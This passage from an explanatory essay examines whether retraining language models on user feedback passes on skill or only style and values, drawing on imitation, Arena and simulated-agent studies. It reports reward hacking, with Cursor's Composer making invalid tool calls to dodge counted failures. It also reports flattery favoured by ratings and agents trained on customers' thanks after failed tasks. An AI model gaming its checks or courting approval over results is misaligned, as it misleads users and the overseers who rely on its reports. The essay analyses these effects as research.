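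The AI text that this kind of checking misses is more worrying for the feedback loop. If reviewers catch text that looks like a chatbot's, the AI text left in the training data will be text that doesn't, perhaps because someone like Alice asked for it to be disguised. This text lacks surface signs such as em dashes but still contains the model's underlying judgments.

AI-made ratings would probably do more damage than AI-made prose, because ratings steer reinforcement learning and have no writing style that could reveal their source. They would also be worse than careless or hostile ratings. A fourth contractor told Cox about picking answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst. Suppose honest raters prefer the better of two answers 60% of the time, and one rater in ten reverses their judgment. The better answer then wins 58% of the time, and its lead in reward under the Bradley–Terry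 formula falls from 0.41 to 0.32, so the signal is weaker but still favors the better answer.

Now suppose honest raters slightly dislike a flattering answer and choose it 48% of the time, while one rater in ten lets a chatbot decide, and the chatbot picks the flattering answer 90% of the time. The flattering answer now wins

0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 52.2%

of comparisons, and training will favour it. The numbers are invented, and a chatbot might just as well be stricter about flattery than people are. But its errors all lean the same way, so hiring more raters who use it won't cancel them out.

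Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that full model collapse probably isn't happening in the real world, because even 10% human data compensates for the AI-generated data. But flattery could still spread with so little human data, according to the tipping-point formula.

### Text that developers add on purpose

Developers often want model-written text in their training data, as GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data showed, though all these defences assume they want to keep it out. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists information that its researchers "provide or generate" among the company's training sources. Models also judge outputs. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes giving Claude written principles that guide its training and these judgments.

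Model-written examples are cheap, and a developer can produce them for exactly the situation it wants to cover, as Tice and colleagues did with their stories about well-behaved AI. A developer that banned them all would lose those benefits and still have flattering human text in its training data. Filtering for traits makes more sense than filtering for authorship, but developers need to know which traits to look for.

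Anthropic's interviews with retiring models could influence new models without going through the training data, because the people who design the new models see the answers. This route may have no effect, but it is easier to inspect than the others because the company would know the old model's requests and its own response to them. The answers come from training, though, so a company that followed them could be reinforcing its own earlier choices.

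### What can outsiders check?

According to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you*, developers faced no requirement in December 2024 to disclose the exact sources of their training data. The EU's AI Act now requires summaries of that data, but they don't cover what a filter removed, how much weight a developer gave to user ratings or how many of its supposedly human-written examples probably came from a chatbot.

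Outsiders can do some checking themselves. Site owners can see in their server logs whether a company's crawler obeys robots.txt. Researchers can ask a model to recite a canary string or a known article, as DFRLab did with Llama, though this works best on models with public weights. Anyone can compare successive versions of a model to see whether they share a verbal habit. None of these methods shows why a habit appeared.

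Some of the most informative details have come from leaks. Before Cox's report, OpenAI's public pages discussed human review mainly in connection with safety and rule-breaking, according to International Business Times. When Cox asked whether OpenAI had ever told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly, but after the report was published it pointed to a page stating that people may review content to "improve model performance".

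## Do deployment feedback loops pass on skill, or mainly style and values?

Developers keep users' conversations in the hope of building a better model from them, but the next model might become better at the work people bring or only more appealing to them. In the bread example, a more skilled model would name the real cause of a dense loaf more often. If its style or values changed instead, it would give the same advice in a manner people prefer, or become readier to praise, agree or refuse.

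### What depends on the answer

A released model normally learns nothing from the people who use it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a way to change this, calls such a model a "static artifact". If a chatbot gives a thousand bakers the wrong explanation for a failed loaf on Monday, it will give the same one on Tuesday, even if half of them corrected it. A user's correction helps for the rest of the conversation, and a memory feature may carry it into her next one, but it doesn't help anyone else.

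Retraining on usage could let the next model learn from all users. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies are discarding their most valuable data, and compares today's model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to do an internship. It estimates that 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes into serving users, and that this work currently does little to improve the model. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* describes what might happen if models did learn from this work. The best model would attract the most demanding work, learn from it and pull further ahead. Companies would want to release models sooner, because they would lose a month of learning for every month they used a model only internally. Testing safety once, before release, would make less sense for a model that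 changes every day.

A deployment feedback loop can give the leading company a growing lead in ability only if it passes on skill. If it mainly passes on style and values, the company ends up with a model that suits its own users better, which may be good for business.

The main obstacle, according to the first essay, is that changing a model's weights takes a huge number of similar examples. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests code as a programmer types, trains on more than 400 million requests a day, and all of them give the same kind of feedback, which is whether the programmer accepted the suggestion. A company's peculiar way of filing invoices may come up ten times. A new employee would learn it in an afternoon, but ten examples would barely change a model's weights. Isolated facts may need far fewer examples, as the poisoning experiment suggested.

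### The case for drift

Training on ratings favours agreement, and the best-documented cases (GPT-4o's flattery, the goblins and the warmer tone of GPT-5.1) all concern manner.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) showed that style can pass easily between models while knowledge does not. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Much of the data consisted of conversations that users had posted on a sharing website, so the experiment also tested what happens when chatbot text on the web ends up in another model's training. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but more specific tests showed that the imitators had not gained ChatGPT's knowledge.

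| | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes in an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Score on factual questions (13-billion-parameter model) | 20 | 15 | 31 |

(The first figure in the ChatGPT column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.) In one example, the imitator answered a technical question with an overview, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong. The imitators also produced less toxic text as the amount of imitation data grew, so some of ChatGPT's values, or at least its habits of refusal, passed to them along with its style.

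Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of fine-tuning data, roughly a thousandth of the amount used in pre-training. They think fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has.

But imitation could pass on skill when the training data concentrated on one task. Training the same 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised its score from 20 to 27, which closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Ordinary chat logs spread the training examples over thousands of tasks.

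*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing deployment data. It examines Chatbot Arena, where companies can collect the questions people ask their models. To measure the value of these data, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere three times, changing only the share of training data from the Arena. They then compared each version with a similarly sized Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

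| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues think this suggests that Arena data improve performance on the Arena and little else. The fall on MMLU may be noise, since it did not grow with the share of Arena data and they trained each version only once.

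The gain on ArenaHard is harder to classify. Many of its questions involve code or mathematics, so some of the improvement may be real ability at what Arena users ask about. Some may also come from familiarity, because 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Repetition distorts a leaderboard, but training on last month's questions may still be useful to a developer whose customers ask the same things every month.

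*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences. This is a fair criticism of votes cast after reading two short answers, but it applies less well to products whose users face the consequences of the result.

### The case for skill

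A conversation log contains much more information than a thumbs-up. It records which tasks people bring, and their replies often show what went wrong, as when someone asks for a missing label on the vertical axis of a chart. In the conversations that Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later stages of long exchanges. Most of it was negative.

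Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much a user's comment helps a model correct an answer. They planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a database command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes every user. They then asked models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors with the comment and 42.7% without it, while a larger model fixed 95.6% with it and 86.3% without. On complaints from real conversations, the small model's rates were 53% with the comment and 26% without, and the larger model's were 89% and 70%.

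The planted errors are stronger evidence than the real conversations. The test in the real conversations was whether the new answer dealt with the user's complaint, and only one of the two versions had seen the complaint, so some gap between them was inevitable. The automatic checker also agreed poorly with human annotators on those cases. The experiment measured revisions within a conversation, not what a model retains after training.

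Buening, Hübotter and colleagues did train on such replies. Their method, described in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), uses the user's next message as a hint. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies with a full sentence, and she complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. The training signal for each token is

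ln(probability after seeing the complaint / probability before)

Suppose the hint lowers the probability of the unwanted word "water" from 40% to 5%. The signal is then ln(0.125), or about −2.1, and training makes the word less likely next time. The model learns to do without the hint what it could already do with it. This can turn a correction into a default, but it can't teach something that neither the user nor the model knew. If the woman's flour was stale and nobody suspected it, her complaint would not help a later model diagnose the problem.

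Buening and colleagues applied this method to about 14,000 real conversations and four small open models. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on all five tests, including a rise from 83.9% to 85.0% on following precise instructions. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, changed by between −0.1 and +0.8 points across the four models. The smallest Qwen model gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 points on hard questions, many of them about code or mathematics. Doing what a user asked involves more than style, so these are gains in skill of a kind, though the models' knowledge hardly changed. The study compared each model before and after training, with no control group given the same amount of training on other data.

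Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, on user logs in several ways. Before this training, the model scored 26.0 on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Training it to favour answers users had praised and avoid those they had criticised lowered the score to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the source of the logs. Some of the praise came from people who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and congratulated it when it complied.

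Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers to randomly chosen user questions raised the small model's score to about 29. When the stronger model also saw the users' complaints and tried to address them, the score was only about 24, lower than before fine-tuning, although the complaints helped on an easier test. The users supplied useful questions, but most of the improvement came from the stronger model. The complaints may have taught the small model to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts when a request is already clear.

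A complaint can also apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe, then says it should be vegan. A model that learned from this to make all pasta vegan would be worse. In their data, a model classified only 47.9% of complaints as ones that should change the answer for everyone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) similarly notes that one reply may call for several changes in different circumstances, or offer no reliable basis for any lasting change.

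### When the signal checks the result

Feedback loops are most likely to pass on skill when the reward depends on whether the work succeeded. A program passing its tests is better evidence of skill than a user's compliment. A programmer keeping the code falls somewhere in between, since people also keep code with bugs they haven't found.

Cursor's products show the strength of this kind of signal and its limits. After training on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, the Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher, according to Cursor. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions changed by a factor of

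0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

or about 1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. This is a useful ability, but it is different from writing better code.

Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, learned to avoid rejection in a less useful way, by making invalid calls to software tools on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so these failures didn't count against the model. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. They argue that such tricks are harder to hide in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice and complain. That is reasonable for code, where users can see when it doesn't work.

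The retraining formula applies to skill as well as to habits. Suppose a model solves 40% of a certain kind of problem, and correct answers survive into the next training set three times as often as wrong ones. If the next model reproduces what it sees, it solves 67%. If users can't tell right from wrong, k is 1 and the figure stays at 40%. If they slightly prefer confident mistakes, so that k is 0.9, it falls to 37.5%. (The numbers are invented, and solving new problems is harder than repeating a phrase, so real gains would be smaller.)

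Selection matters because a deployment loop usually lacks a stronger teacher. A small model can learn from a better one by copying it, as Vicuna did and as Dubiński and colleagues' student did when it learned to count letters. But a successor is meant to surpass its predecessor, so it needs data in which correct answers are more common than they were in the predecessor's output. The planning experiment achieved this by having a program discard every failed plan, but most chatbot conversations have no program to filter out wrong answers.

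### A small model that learned on the job

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested how long a model can keep improving on its users' reactions, using 127 runs of very small Qwen models over weeks and months of nightly training. In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in a simulated online store. Each day it handled 30 requests, such as finding men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and a simulated user reacted to each purchase. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Its score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched 50 requests it never trained on, and started at about 13.

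| Who chose the lessons | Average score after 14 days | Average score later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 14 | |
| The store's own scoring system | 63 | 62 after 60 days |
| The model itself | 27 | |
| The model, after seeing the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
| A separate model reading the user's reaction (final version) | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

The store's scoring system checked whether each purchase was right, which no real product can do for every task. With these scores, the model learned quickly and kept its gains. When the model judged its own work instead, it improved almost as fast at first, reaching 55 after a week, but then lost most of the gain.

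Kongsilp therefore built a separate judge, whose weights never changed, to read users' reactions. An early version failed when the simulated users became more realistic, because the new users were polite. One user whose shoes were never added to the basket wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the judge gave this the top score. Three of the five runs with that judge trained on one to three such failures and collapsed after the first night. Across all versions of the separate judge, seven of 20 runs trained on at least one failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3.

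The final version of the judge ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict on the result. With this judge, four of the five runs stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks, then faded to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Hardly any of their lessons were failures by then, but the judge had become so strict that it accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the store's scoring system chose them. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the fading open, because some earlier runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks.

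The skill was modest, since the model learned to finish a purchase but chose products no better than before. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the test tasks, because it usually ran out of steps, and its purchases earned an average of 67 points. After training with the store's scores, it bought something in 99% of the tasks, but its purchases earned an average of only 63 points. Multiplying the purchase rate by the average points gives 12.7 before training and 62.4 after, almost exactly the overall scores.

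### When users can't see the result

In another experiment, Kongsilp ran the models as agents in simulated customer service, where the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights, the agent failed to do it, and the customer thanked it warmly. The judge correctly took the thanks as a sign of satisfaction and accepted the conversation for training. Across all runs with this judge, the agent had succeeded in only about 20% of the accepted conversations. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of test tasks at the start and 4% a month later.

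Tests before any training show that customers' gratitude can be a misleading sign of success. In retail tasks, the judge found clear approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, so successes were about eight times as likely to be selected for training. In airline tasks, it found clear approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so failures were five times as likely to be selected. One likely reason is that the right response to some airline requests is to refuse them, and customers rarely thank an agent for saying no. Selecting for approval in these tasks therefore favours agreement at the expense of skill.

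Even with accurate lessons, where success was determined from the database, the larger model improved only on some tasks. It rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks, but fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks and from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it had never practised. Nearly three-quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often, so a loop that trains on successes may narrow a model to what it already does well. The tests were small and each setting had only three runs, so the retail change could be due to chance.

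All these experiments used simulated users, including shoppers that Kongsilp designed, and models that were tiny by commercial standards. Larger models may judge their own work better and forget less. But a larger judge would not help when customers don't know that the task failed, because their reactions don't contain that information.

### Why changes in skill are harder to see

The published record probably makes drift look more common than it is. Users complained about goblins and flattery, and OpenAI had to explain them. If usage data made a model slightly better at writing database queries, few people would notice, and the company would have little reason to reveal how it did this.

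Small changes in ability are also hard to measure. If training raised flattery from 10% of answers to 45%, as in the earlier example, 50 answers from each model would be enough to detect the change. If the same training raised success on coding tasks from 60% to 61%, distinguishing the improvement from chance would take about 18,000 tasks per model, or fewer if both models attempted the same tasks.

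Common tests can also reward the wrong thing. Raters missed the factual weakness of ChatGPT's imitators because the answers sounded confident. Automatic judges can also overlook real corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real complaints where only the revision informed by the user had fixed the problem. A strong language model, asked which revision was better, chose the corrected one in just 34% of cases for the larger model's answers and 54% for the small model's. These figures are rough because the checker matched human judgment poorly on real conversations. The same judge did better on planted errors, choosing the right answer 54.6% and 80.9% of the time.

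Outsiders can't tell how much of the coding skill of Cursor's Composer 2.5, if any, came from training on programmers' usage. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* places the model third on an index of coding agents, but Cursor built it on Kimi, an open model from another company, and trained it further on data it has not disclosed. Cursor's published live comparison tested an earlier model, Composer 1.5, and covered edits kept, dissatisfied messages and speed, but not whether the code was correct.

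### The experiment that would separate them

A developer could answer the question by training the same model several times, from the same starting point and for the same number of steps, while changing only the deployment data:

- One version would get none, with other training data in their place.
- Another would get users' questions, with answers from a source unconnected to the deployed model.
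- Another would get the same questions with the deployed model's answers, chosen at random.
- The last would get those questions and answers with the users' reactions as well.

The researchers would then score every version on tasks with checkable results, such as coding problems graded by hidden tests, and separately count habits such as flattery and overused words. They would need some tasks from after the training data ended, to see whether the model had learned anything beyond the questions it was trained on, and others unlike anything in the logs, to detect the narrowing that Kongsilp found.

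If a model trained only on users' questions did as well on checkable tasks as one also trained on their reactions, users would mainly be helping by showing the developer what to practise. If adding reactions improved the checkable results further, the loop would be passing on skill in the full sense. If reactions made people prefer the answers and increased flattery but left correctness unchanged, that would be drift. The Arena experiment varied the amount of data but did not separate questions from reactions. Cursor already compares versions of Composer with and without live training, so it could partly answer the question by running hidden tests on both.

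The experiment would have to run for several rounds of retraining. In Kongsilp's store, the model that judged itself was at 55 on day 7, close to the 62 of the model that learned from the true results. A week later, they were at 27 and 63.
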